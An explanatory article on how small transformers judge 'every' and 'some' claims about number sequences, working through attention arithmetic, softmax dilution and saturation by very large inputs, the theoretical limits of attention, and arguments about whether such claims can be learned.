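# How transformers judge "every" and "some" claims by their largest input

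## Quantified statements over a sequence and how a transformer reads them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of items and predicts what comes next. One way to test how well such a network handles simple logic is to train it on a claim whose truth depends on a whole sequence, for instance the claim that every number in a list is positive, and then to count its errors. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2026), in *SSA*, did this with small transformers at Toulouse, and they printed one failure in detail. The model's input was:

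(1, True, −2, False, 3, False, 70)

A verdict on the claim "every number so far is positive" follows each of the first three numbers. The claim is true at 1, false at −2, and still false at 3 because the sequence contains −2. It is false at 70 for the same reason, but the model answered True.

Seventy is positive, so True would be the right answer if the sequence contained only 70. Naim and colleagues conclude that the model did in effect judge the 70 alone, and they report the same behaviour on other sequences in which one number is far larger than those in the training data. They chose the task partly because it is simple and partly because it matters for reasoning in general. Whether one statement follows from others is a question about every possible case, so a network that mishandles "every" is poorly equipped to reason.

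### What "every" and "some" require

A *quantified statement* is a claim about how many members of a collection have a property. Here the collection is a finite sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and the property is being greater than zero. The *universal claim*, "every number is positive", is true if xᵢ > 0 for every i from 1 to n. The *existential claim*, "some number is positive", is true if xᵢ > 0 for at least one i. Linguists state the same definitions in terms of sets. In the text *Generalized Quantifiers*, "all A are B" is true when A is a subset of B, and "some A are B" is true when A and B share a member.

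In conversation, "some" often suggests "but not all". The definition doesn't, so both claims are true of the sequence 1, 2, 3. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), which tests language models with questions about coloured cubes and blocks, also uses "all" to mean every item and "some" to mean at least one.

A single element can show that an "every" claim is false or that a "some" claim is true, but the opposite answers require checking the whole list. Suppose that a list has forty numbers and that the first thirty-nine are positive. "Every number is positive" is still undecided, because the fortieth may be −0.1, which would make the claim false. A number like that, which lacks the property and so refutes the universal claim, is a *counterexample*, and a reader who finds one can stop there. For "some number is positive", the first positive number is a *witness*, which establishes the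 existential claim whatever comes after it. In the opening example, the counterexample was in second place, so the model only had to retain it.

On a finite sequence, "every" is equivalent to a chain of ANDs (x₁ is positive and x₂ is positive, and so on to xₙ) and "some" to a chain of ORs. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) mention this reduction in *Limits for learning with Language Models* before turning to the harder case of infinite sequences. There, a counterexample to a false "every" claim appears after finitely many steps, but no finite stretch can confirm a true one. With further assumptions about how language models assign probabilities, they argue that such models cannot learn the full meaning of "every". The number task uses only finite sequences, with at most 200 numbers in each test sequence.

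The truth of an "every" or "some" claim about a whole sequence doesn't depend on the order of the items. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) treats this as a general feature of quantifiers in natural language, which concern quantities. By contrast, the truth of a claim about "the first three" can change when the items are reordered. Reordering can also change the intermediate verdicts for "every" and "some", which make up the training format. For "every", the sequence 1, −2, 3 gives True, False, False, while −2, 1, 3 gives False throughout.

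### The labelled prompt

The *prompt*, the input that the model has to continue, alternates numbers and labels and ends on a number: (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ). The model has to supply the missing label f(xₙ). The notation can mislead, since f(x₂) looks like a fact about x₂ alone. Naim, Bhar and Asher (2025), in *Scaled Signed Averaging Improves In-Context and Early Learning Benchmark Performance*, the first version of the same work, define the label as the truth value for the sequence that ends at that number. That is why 3 carries the label False in the opening example although 3 is positive. For the four numbers of that example the running verdicts are:

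| Claim | 1 | −2 | 3 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number so far is positive | True | False | False | False |
| Some number so far is positive | True | True | True | True |

When the group later tested large pretrained models on the task, it stated the same rule in English and added worked examples. One example, for "some", is the list −0.1, −9, −0.11, 5, 0, 3.5, whose verdicts are False three times and then True three times. The verdict switches at 5, the first witness, and stays True at the zero that follows. A running verdict can switch only once, from True to False for "every" and from False to True for "some". The label just before the 70 in the opening example therefore already determined the answer. The model's input contained that label, another False label and the −2, but the model still answered True.

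The Toulouse papers describe the task as *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The term closely fits the group's other task, because each prompt gives points on a straight line with a new slope and intercept, and the model has to work out the line from them. It fits "every" and "some" less well, because Naim and colleagues treat the two words as separate tasks, each with one claim that does not vary. A model can therefore learn the rule during training, and the prompt need only supply the sequence and the earlier verdicts.

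The training numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 95 per cent of them fall between −2 and 2. A value of 70 is far outside the range of the training data. The group calls a sequence with one or more such values a *deviant sequence*.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its first operation, the *embedding*, turns each *token* (an item of the input, here a number or a label) into a vector. In the Toulouse models, the embedding of a number x is x·W, where W is a learned vector of 256 entries. The vector for 3 therefore points in the same direction as the vector for 1 and is three times as long, and the vector for −2 points in the opposite direction. The models use a linear map to embed the labels too.

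At this stage the vector for a token contains nothing about its neighbours. *Attention* is the operation that carries information from one token to another, and a transformer performs it in units called heads. Each head has three learned matrices, Q, K and V. To compute its output at position i, the head goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the vector eᵢ at that position by Q. The result is the *query*.
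2. It multiplies the vector eⱼ of each token up to and including position i by K, which gives that token's *key*, and by V, which gives its *value*.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the query vector. The result is the *attention logit*, a raw score of token j for position i.
4. It turns the logits into *attention weights* by means of a *scoring function*, normally *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
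5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products.

In one line:

$$C_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,Ve_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(Qe_i)^{\top}(Ke_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here Cᵢ is the output, αᵢⱼ the attention weight and sᵢⱼ the logit. The sums stop at i because these are *decoder* models, like language models, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that Q or K can absorb the division by √dₖ, so it does not change which functions a head can represent.

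A small example of the arithmetic uses three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 1.5, without labels, and reduces every vector and matrix to a single number. Each number is its own embedding, and Q = 0.5, K = 1 and V = 1. The query at the third position is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and dₖ is 1.

| Token | Key and value | Logit | e to the logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.455 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.472 | 0.09 |
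| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 3.080 | 0.62 |

The output is 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.09 × (−1) + 0.62 × 1.5, or about 0.97. This head would be of little use for "every", since the one counterexample has the smallest weight and barely affects the sum. Changing only Q, to −0.5, flips the sign of the logits, which raises the weight on −1 to 0.68 and lowers the output to about −0.41. Later parts of the network could use that negative output as a sign of a counterexample. Training determines which tokens get weight by adjusting Q, K and V. But the logits are products of the inputs, so they also grow with the size of the inputs, whatever values training settles on.

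Attention is one of several components in a transformer layer, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard list. Each layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, so that different heads can weight the same tokens differently. A *feedforward block* then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Residual connections* add the input of each of these parts to its output, which keeps the earlier vector available further on. *Layer normalisation* rescales the vector at each position to a standard size to keep the numbers in a workable range. The network stacks these layers, so from the second layer on, the heads combine vectors that already mix information from several tokens. The Toulouse group's main model has 12 layers with 8 heads each. At the end, a learned dot product turns the vector at the last position into a single score,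 which determines whether the answer is True or False.

### Shortcuts and behaviour on unusual inputs

A *shortcut* is a rule that agrees with the intended one on familiar inputs but departs from it on others. In the number task, a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero is positive half the time, so the chance that n of them are all positive is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for twenty numbers. A model could answer False to "every" for any list of twenty or more such numbers without checking any signs, and it would almost never be wrong. But it would give the wrong answer for a list of twenty-five positive numbers. Low error on familiar data therefore doesn't show which rule a model uses. In the 2025 version, Naim and colleagues use "learned" to mean an expected error close to zero on data like the training data, so a model with a good enough shortcut would count as having learned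 the task.

The *largest-element shortcut* is to answer a quantified statement using only the largest input. "Largest" can refer to signed value or magnitude. The 70 in the opening example is the largest input in both senses, so distinguishing them would take a different example, such as one with −70 in its place.

It is less clear that this rule is a shortcut in the full sense. In the sequence 0.5, −1 and 1.5, the largest number on either reading is 1.5, which is positive, so the rule gives True for "every", but the right answer is False. Sequences like this are common in the training data, and a model that always followed the rule would make many errors on them. The Toulouse models make few, so they do not apply the largest-element rule to all ordinary sequences.

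That allows two explanations of how the model handles the 70. The model may have learned in training to go by the largest number under certain conditions, such as when it is much larger than the rest, and a 70 easily meets that condition. Or training may have fitted Q and K to numbers mostly between −2 and 2 without settling what they would do with a 70. The attention formula returns weights for any input, including inputs it was never tuned for, so its weights for a 70 may produce answers that seem to follow a rule even though the model never learned one. Naim and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, remarking that Q and K were never trained on such values.

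If the model learned to judge claims by the largest number, it should make extra errors within the training range, on sequences where one number stands out from the others and its sign points to the wrong answer. If the behaviour occurs only on unusual inputs, it should begin as the largest number moves out of the training range, and training on a wider range of numbers should make it begin at larger numbers.

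## Correct procedures for "every" and "some", compared with the largest-element rule

A transformer could evaluate "every" and "some" correctly in several ways, which differ in how well they work on long lists. Four are simple enough to write down exactly: averaging, searching, comparing extremes, and keeping a running state. The largest-element rule resembles comparing extremes, but it is correct only for "some", and only if "largest" means the highest signed value.

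### Four correct procedures

An attention head can measure the share of counterexamples by averaging. If Q or K is zero, every logit is zero, and softmax gives each of n numbers the weight 1/n. If the value is 1 for a counterexample and 0 for a positive number, the head's output is k/n, where k is the number of counterexamples. "Every number is positive" is true exactly when the output is 0. A single counterexample makes the output 0.025 in a list of 40 numbers and 0.005 in a list of 200. For "some", the value is 1 for positive numbers, and the claim is true when the output is above 0.

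The head has to average signs, because an average of the numbers can be positive even when one of them is negative. The mean of 1, −2, 3 and 70, for example, is 18. By the attention formula above, a value computed directly from the embedding is proportional to the number, so uniform attention over these values gives only the mean. A feedforward block would first have to turn each number into a signal for its sign, which a later head could average.

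Search gives a counterexample a higher logit than the other numbers. If one counterexample has logit s and the remaining n − 1 numbers have logit 0, the attention weight of the counterexample is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}$$

At s = 6, this weight is 0.91 for 40 numbers and 0.67 for 200. With the same values as before, the output equals the weight if there is one counterexample and 0 if there is none. More counterexamples raise the output, so a single one is the hardest case. These figures ignore the labels in the prompt. If the labels also have logit 0, they roughly double the number of other tokens, and the weight falls to 0.84 for 40 numbers and 0.50 for 200.

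The comparison of extremes relies on two equivalences: "some number is positive" is true exactly when the maximum of the list is above 0, and "every number is positive" is true exactly when the minimum is above 0. An attention head can approximate the maximum with logits that increase with the numbers, and the minimum with logits that decrease as the numbers increase. The network then only has to check the sign of the head's output.

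A running state combines the previous truth value with the sign of the new number. For "every", the state starts as True, and the rule is

$$T_i = T_{i-1}\ \text{and}\ (x_i>0)$$

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes the "every" procedure as a left-to-right scan that assumes the claim is true and switches to False at the first counterexample. The "some" version starts at False and updates the verdict with "or" instead of "and", so it switches to True at the first number that fits. The labelled prompt supplies the previous verdict, so the model needs only the last label and the last number, however long the list is. The procedure carries mistakes forward, however. If the model has to produce the verdicts itself and writes False too early for "every", no later number can correct it.

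### What the largest element decides

The signed maximum decides "some" exactly, since it is the comparison of extremes for that claim. It does not decide "every", which depends on the minimum. The element of largest magnitude decides neither claim, as two short lists show:

| List and claim | Correct answer | Answer from the signed maximum | Answer from the largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 3, 70), every number is positive | False | True, from 70 | True, from 70 |
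| (−0.4, 0.3, −70), some number is positive | True | True, from 0.3 | False, from −70 |

The two versions of the rule for "every" give different answers for a list such as (1, 2, −70), unlike for the list with 70. The magnitude version uses −70 and gives False, which is correct, while the signed version uses the maximum, 2, and gives True.

How often the magnitude rule fails on ordinary lists is a short calculation. Assume that each number is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the other signs and of all the magnitudes. The normal distribution in the Toulouse training data meets these conditions. For "every", the rule is wrong when the element of largest magnitude is positive and at least one of the other n − 1 numbers is negative. The probability of that is

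$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\right)=\frac12-2^{-n}$$

For "some", the largest-element rule is wrong when the number with the largest magnitude is negative and at least one other number is positive. This is as likely as the rule's error for "every". The signed maximum gives a wrong answer for "every" whenever the list contains both signs, so its error rate is 1 − 2^(1−n), twice that of the largest-element rule.

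| Length n | Magnitude rule, either claim | Signed maximum, "every" | Signed maximum, "some" | Always False, "every" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.001 |

At these rates, a nearly perfect model could use the magnitude rule on only a small share of such data. If a model applied the rule to some ten-number lists, chosen without regard to whether the rule works on them, it would be wrong on about half of those lists. A total error below 1 per cent would therefore mean that it used the rule on at most about 2 per cent of all ten-number lists. The model could still be using the conditional rule described earlier, for lists in which one number stands out.

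For "some", low error cannot rule out the signed maximum, because that rule is correct. For "every", low error on random lists rules out both largest-element rules but not always answering False, which is more accurate than either rule on lists of three or more. Lists with exactly one negative number in a random place are a harder test. The magnitude rule is right on them only if the negative number has the largest magnitude, which has probability 1/n, so the rule fails on 97.5 per cent of such lists at length 40.

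### One counterexample in a long list

In both averaging and search, the signal from a single counterexample weakens as the list grows. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied how far this restricts what a transformer can compute. Part of the analysis replaces softmax with *hard attention*, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest logit. Hahn proved that, for any such network, fixing a small fraction of the inputs in the right way makes the output depend on only a bounded number of the others, however long the input is.

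That rules out tasks in which every input matters, such as *parity*, or deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It does not rule out "every". Hahn gives the example of strings that consist only of 1s, which a hard-attention head can recognise with the search procedure, by attending to a 0 if there is one. The proof for parity does not apply here because a single 0 is enough to determine the answer, and the network can then ignore the rest of the string.

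*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) addresses a different limitation, which affects softmax attention. Hahn proved in a lemma that changing one symbol of an input of length n changes the network's output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Replacing one number in a list of positive numbers with a counterexample reverses the correct answer, but in a long list it barely changes the output. The network can still classify both lists correctly, but its outputs for them must lie close together on either side of the dividing line, so it gives each correct answer a probability only slightly above one half. Lists with many counterexamples don't have this problem.

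The lemma assumes a finite set of possible symbols, so it does not cover arbitrary real numbers. It also concerns confidence, and a network can still solve parity within its limits. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that does so at every length, and they confirmed its perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. As they point out, attention always averages, so the first step uses a head with uniform weights to compute the share of 1s rather than their count. A second coordinate records 1/n, which the head obtains from a special token at the start of every string.

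The same device works for "every". A fixed cut-off on the share of counterexamples fails as the list grows. With a cut-off of 0.0125, halfway between 0 and 1/40, one counterexample among 40 numbers is enough to give the answer False, but a list of 200 numbers needs three. If the network also has 1/n, where n is the length of the list, it can compute the score (k − 1/2)/n, where k is the number of counterexamples. This score is negative without a counterexample and positive with one at any length. For 200 numbers the score is −0.0025 or +0.0025, which a standard output function turns into probabilities of 0.4994 and 0.5006. These are on the correct sides of one half but very close to it. In principle, multiplying the score by 4,000 would make both answers confident for lists of up to 200 numbers, but with fixed parameters the two probabilities would still approach one half as the length grew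 without bound.

Chiang and Cholak found two ways to restore confidence on longer strings. One is layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its own spread, so that a score of 0.0025 becomes as large as a score of 2.5. In its original form, layer normalisation can make the error measure as small as desired at any length. Practical implementations add a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, so confidence still falls as strings grow, though more slowly.

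Their other remedy multiplies the attention logits by the logarithm of n. The counterexample's weight in the search formula becomes n^s/(n^s + n − 1). At s = 2 this is 0.976 for 40 numbers and 0.995 for 200, so the weight now rises with length. Chiang and Cholak tested this scaling on the task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. Ordinary transformers trained on short strings could have difficulty with longer ones, and the scaling fixed the problem. Transformers did not learn parity in practice, although the hand-built network shows that a solution exists.

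Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general form of the weakening. Suppose that all logits lie within a range of width δ. Then each attention weight αⱼ over n items satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\le \alpha_j\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

As n grows, every attention weight must go to zero, including the weight on the item that matters. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the inputs come from a fixed set of vectors, so the logits stay bounded in every layer and the result applies to every head that covers the whole input. If the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, the inequality still holds for any head whose logits stay within a fixed range, as they do in the first layer when the numbers are bounded. Very large numbers widen that range and can make attention collapse onto one token instead.

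The value s = 6 in the search example is realistic for language models. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of program code through two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest logit in each head. The average was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one. At s = 6, a single counterexample among 4,000 items would receive a weight of 0.09. The weight would probably be even lower in these models, because the gap to a typical token is smaller than the measured gap to the lowest one. But some heads had much wider gaps, up to 32.74.

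The group also trained a small network with one attention head to find the item with the largest value in a set and report a feature of it. The training sets had at most 16 items, and the larger test sets drew their values from the same distribution. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy fell as follows:

| Items in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
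| 16,384 | 12.4% |

This experiment is most relevant to the comparison of extremes. Finding a maximum is harder than the idealised search, because the second-largest value also gets closer to the largest as the set grows. Evaluating "some" is less demanding. A network doesn't have to identify the largest number, because a mixture of several large positive numbers still has the correct sign. The table may therefore overstate how quickly such a head would fail on "some" or "every". The difficult case is still a list whose only counterexample is a small negative number.

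Veličković and colleagues also tried to sharpen the weights after training by dividing the logits by a smaller number when the weights were spread out. Accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. Putting all the weight on the item with the highest logit is risky, because in large sets that may be the wrong item.

A running state avoids the long average if the previous verdict is available, but the head still has to find that verdict among all the other tokens. The state takes only two values, so the task is *regular*, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can carry it out. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on short sequences from 15 regular and non-regular tasks and tested them on longer ones. They tried five ways of encoding position in the transformers and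 scored each type of network by its best result from ten random starts, but the transformers still failed to generalise on the non-regular tasks.

"Every" and "some" are regular, so that negative result does not cover them. Transformers can still fail on regular languages such as parity, which needs only two states. Parity's state changes at every 1, while the state for "every" or "some" changes at most once.

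### Which examples trained attention selects

After training, the weight does not always go to the largest input. In *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, Le, Lok and colleagues (2026) analysed a softmax head that estimates a hidden threshold. Each prompt contains numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, labelled 1 if they are at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The largest number labelled 1 is a good estimate because it is the closest number at or below the threshold.

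The head gives a number X with label Y the logit λY + μX and outputs the weighted average of the numbers. Training adjusts only λ, which raises the weight of numbers labelled 1, and μ, which raises the weight of larger numbers. Le and colleagues proved that, from a suitable starting point, training first balances the two parameters and then increases both. Attention concentrates on the largest number with label 1, not the largest number overall.

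In the simulations, the thresholds lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and the ratio of λ to μ approached about 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a number just below the threshold has a logit of about 0.8μ + 0.6μ, or 1.4μ, while a number close to 1 has label 0 and a logit of about μ. Once μ is large, the first number receives far more weight although it is smaller. The sharpening is slow because μ grows with the fourth root of training time, so doubling μ takes sixteen times as long.

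Le and colleagues tested this estimator with fixed, trained heads on prompts of 32 to 4,096 examples, and its error fell with length until it reached a floor set by the amount of training data. This task can tolerate the loss of sharpness seen in the maximum-finding experiment because, as more numbers fall just below the threshold, attention can spread over many of them and still give a good average. A lone counterexample has no similar numbers close to it, so attention that moves away from it goes to numbers with the wrong sign.

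The study therefore shows that softmax training can produce a rule that combines labels with size, and that a preference for large inputs need not override the labels. But the researchers built both terms into the logit, so training only set their strengths, and all the numbers lay between 0 and 1. The result does not establish which token a 12-layer model would select when one input is far outside its training range.

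### Whether a model can learn "every" from finite strings

A network may be able to represent a correct procedure without being able to learn it from examples. Asher and colleagues' argument about "every" concerns learning. They consider strings such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue, object 3 is not blue", each of which describes a collection, and ask whether a model can learn which strings make "every object is blue" true. Their definition of learning requires that, after a finite amount of training, the model assign a probability above a fixed cut-off to all the strings that fit the claim and only those.

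In one version of the argument, a language model calculates the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, so the probability falls as the string grows. If every "is blue" has a probability of 0.99, a string of 100 such statements has a probability of 0.37 and a string of 500 has 0.007. Whatever the cut-off is, a long enough string will fall below it even if all its objects are blue, and the model will wrongly exclude that string.

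The other version drops this assumption about products and supposes that the model starts with no preference among hypotheses and updates only on evidence. For strings with m more statements than the training maximum of n, Asher and colleagues count 2ᵐ hypotheses that fit the training data and differ only beyond n. The correct hypothesis therefore has no advantage over the others. They conclude that each model has some finite length beyond which it has not learned "every", though the argument does not give that length. The conclusion also covers "some", which is the mirror image of "every".

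Both versions depend heavily on their assumptions. The fixed cut-off applies to the probability of the string, but the number task requires the probability of a label given the string, which can stay near 1 for the correct label even when the string is very improbable. The version without prior preferences describes a learner with no inclination to extend a pattern one way rather than another. Delétang and colleagues note that a network's architecture, training method and starting parameters all create such inclinations. For example, a transformer uses the same Q, K and V at every position, so what it learns about early positions also affects how it treats later ones.

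A separate reply draws on the theory of *learning in the limit*, in which a learner may revise its answer and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. Barman and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the original *SSA* work, discuss this reply and trace it to Osherson and Weinstein. A learner that follows the running-state procedure meets this standard for both "every" and "some", changing its answer at most once, even on an infinite sequence, although it can never confirm a true "every" claim.

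Barman and colleagues answer that the reply assumes what is in dispute. The one-change learner already has a fixed meaning of "every" and uses it to judge a sequence, but the question was how a model could get that meaning from a finite number of uses. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation called "quus" that equals addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations. Similarly, labelled lists of up to 200 numbers fit both "every" and a rule that agrees with "every" up to length 200 but always gives True for longer lists.

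This answer makes a persuasive case that success on any finite set of lists does not prove that a model has the general rule, but it does not show that training fails to produce the rule. To show that, Barman and colleagues add a condition under which the training objective leaves unfamiliar continuations about equally probable. This condition is close to the earlier assumption of no prior preference.

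Their own experiments with addition suggest that real networks tend to learn some solutions rather than others, and that a network's design affects which ones it learns. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested it on numbers three or four digits longer. The ordinary version got none of the sums right. A version with an added code for the position of each digit got 34.2 per cent right, although it had not been trained on the longer numbers either.

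## Why one large input can take most of the attention

In a long list, softmax can spread its weight too thinly for a single counterexample to count. A very large number can have the opposite effect, *saturation*, in which one token receives nearly all of a head's attention weight. Naim and colleagues use saturation to explain why their model answered True at 70. In their account, a large number has a long embedding vector, which produces a logit far above the others. Softmax turns that gap into a weight close to 1, so the head's output comes almost entirely from the large number. The softmax step is mostly sound, though it needs a correction for the length of the list. The step from long vectors to large logits is weaker, because the logit also depends on signs and on where the network normalises its vectors.

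### The gap that softmax needs

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose that a head covers n tokens and that the highest logit exceeds every other logit by at least g. If all the others lie exactly g below it, the search formula from the previous section gives the weight of the top token, with g in place of s. If some lie lower, the top token gets more. Its weight therefore satisfies

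$$\alpha_{\max}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

and every other token has a weight of at most e^(−g). The arithmetic that lets a head pick out a counterexample also lets a large number crowd one out.

According to Naim and colleagues, a gap of about 4 brings the top weight close to 1 and makes all the others negligible. In the 2025 version, they call a difference of 4 "typically sufficient". At that gap, each of the other tokens has a weight of at most 0.018, which is negligible on its own. But in a list of 40 tokens, the other 39 can together have up to 42 per cent of the weight.

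| Tokens | Guaranteed top weight at a gap of 4 | Gap that guarantees 0.90 | Gap that guarantees 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 79 | 0.41 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 399 | 0.12 | 8.2 | 10.6 |

The opening example has seven tokens, so the claim is about right there. It is too low for the longer prompts, since 40 numbers with their labels make 79 tokens and 200 numbers make 399. Solving the bound for the gap that guarantees a weight w gives

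$$g=\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The gap needed thus grows with the logarithm of n, and doubling the number of tokens adds about 0.7 to it.

*Two in context learning tasks with complex functions* (Naim and Asher, 2025) gives an example in which softmax turns the values 1, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.1 into weights between 0.19 and 0.21. When the values are multiplied by 100, the highest leads by 5 and gets a weight of 0.992, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.974. Scaling has an even stronger effect inside an attention head, because a logit is a product of two token vectors. Without normalisation, inputs 1,000 times as large give logits a million times as large.

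### From a large number to a large logit

The length of the embedding x·W grows in proportion to |x|, so Naim and colleagues conclude that saturation is "not merely possible but inevitable" when a sequence contains a deviant value. Once token j has all the weight, the head outputs that token's value vector, Veⱼ. In the first layer, without normalisation, the output for 70 is 70·VW, the same vector the head would produce if 70 were the only input, so it doesn't depend on the −2 or the earlier verdicts.

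A long vector doesn't guarantee a high logit, however, because a dot product also depends on direction. In a first layer without normalisation or position information, substituting x·W into the attention formula gives

$$s_{ij}=a\,x_i x_j,\qquad a=\frac{(QW)^{\top}(KW)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each head has one number, a, which training can make positive or negative. Naim and Asher use the same expression in a proof in a later version of their paper. The worked cases below are derived from this expression, not measured in a trained model, and they leave out the labels.

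The small head in the earlier worked example has a = 0.5, and its list was 0.5, −1 and 1.5. The table shows what happens when a very large number comes just before the last one, and when the last number changes sign.

| Large number | Last number | Logit of the large number | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.5 | 52.5 | almost 1 |
| 70 | −1.5 | −52.5 | almost 0 |
| −70 | 1.5 | −52.5 | almost 0 |
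| −70 | −1.5 | 52.5 | almost 1 |

When the list contains −70 and ends in 1.5, the other three numbers keep the weights they had before, as if the −70 were absent. If a were −0.5, the weight on the large number would be reversed in all four rows. If the last number is only 0.01, the 70 has a logit of 0.35 and receives about a third of the weight. Naim and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that attention tends to conflate magnitude with relevance. In this layer, a larger magnitude moves a logit further from zero, which can lower the weight as easily as raise it.

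In the opening example, 70 is the last number, so its logit for itself is a·70², which is positive whenever a is positive. This logit is enough to saturate even a head whose attention is nearly uniform on the training data. At a = 0.01, the logit for any two numbers between −2 and 2 is between −0.04 and 0.04, so the weights at one position differ by at most about 8 per cent. When 70 comes last, the logits of 1, −2, 3 and 70 are 0.7, −1.4, 2.1 and 49. The 70 leads by 46.9, far more than any list length in the table requires.

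The same head shows where saturation would begin. If the other numbers are at most 2, the gap reaches 4 when the last number is about 21, and 8.3 when it is about 30. Both values lie well outside the training range, which fits the view that training never tuned Q and K for such inputs. In the 2025 version, models trained on numbers with a standard deviation of 10 or 100 ended up with small weights in Q and K. This also fits the product formula, since a must be one hundredth as large to produce the same logits from numbers ten times as large.

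When the last number is 70, a head with negative a instead gives most of its weight to the smallest number. At a = −0.5, the logits of 1, −2, 3 and 70 are −35, 70, −105 and −2,450, so −2 gets practically all the weight. This saturation produces the sharp minimum that the comparison of extremes needs for "every". Naim and Asher prove that, in one layer without normalisation, as the last number grows towards infinity, a head with positive a outputs a multiple of that number and a head with negative a outputs a multiple of the smallest earlier token. A head with a = 0 averages all the tokens.

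Such a layer could contain both the 70 and the counterexample in its output, but in very different sizes. Naim and Asher write the sum over all heads as

$$\text{output}\approx x\,A+B$$

where x is the last number. A depends only on the parameters and the length of the prompt, and whatever the heads found in the earlier tokens affects only B. At x = 70 the last number enters with a factor of 70 and the counterexample with a factor of −2. For the counterexample to prevail, later layers would have to weight its part of the output more than 35 times as heavily, and no fixed ratio is enough for every x. Uniform attention over the raw numbers doesn't remove the problem either, because the 70 keeps their mean positive. A large number can therefore dominate a head through its value alone, even when softmax gives it no more weight than the rest.

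Information about position complicates the signs. If the network adds a position vector pⱼ to each embedding, the logit becomes

$$s_{ij}=a\,x_i x_j+b_j x_i+c_i x_j+d_{ij}$$

where b, c and d depend only on the positions. A very large xⱼ then has a logit of roughly (a·xᵢ + cᵢ)·xⱼ for an ordinary last number xᵢ. The position terms can change which sign attracts attention, but a large number of the other sign still gets a very low logit.

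### What layer normalisation changes

All of these cases assume that attention receives the raw vectors. The exact formula for the layer normalisation of a vector z is

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mathrm{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a small constant. If a network normalises before attention, then z is xW + p, where p is the position vector. As x grows, p and ε become negligible next to xW, and the result approaches

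$$\mathrm{LN}(xW+p)\;\to\;\pm\,\gamma\odot\frac{W-\mathrm{mean}(W)}{\mathrm{sd}(W)}+\beta$$

with a plus sign for positive x and a minus sign for negative x. All very large positive numbers thus produce nearly the same vector. For vectors with m entries, Naim and Asher prove a limit on its length, namely √m times the largest entry of γ in absolute value, plus the length of β. Since Q and K are fixed after training, the logits stay within a fixed range too, and 7,000 can't get a much higher logit than 70. The argument that a larger number inevitably means more saturation no longer works.

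A 70 may still stand out from a 3. How much depends on the position vector. As an illustration, suppose that W and p are uncorrelated and that the spread of p is r times that of W. The share of the normalised vector that comes from the number is then

$$u(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+r^2}}$$

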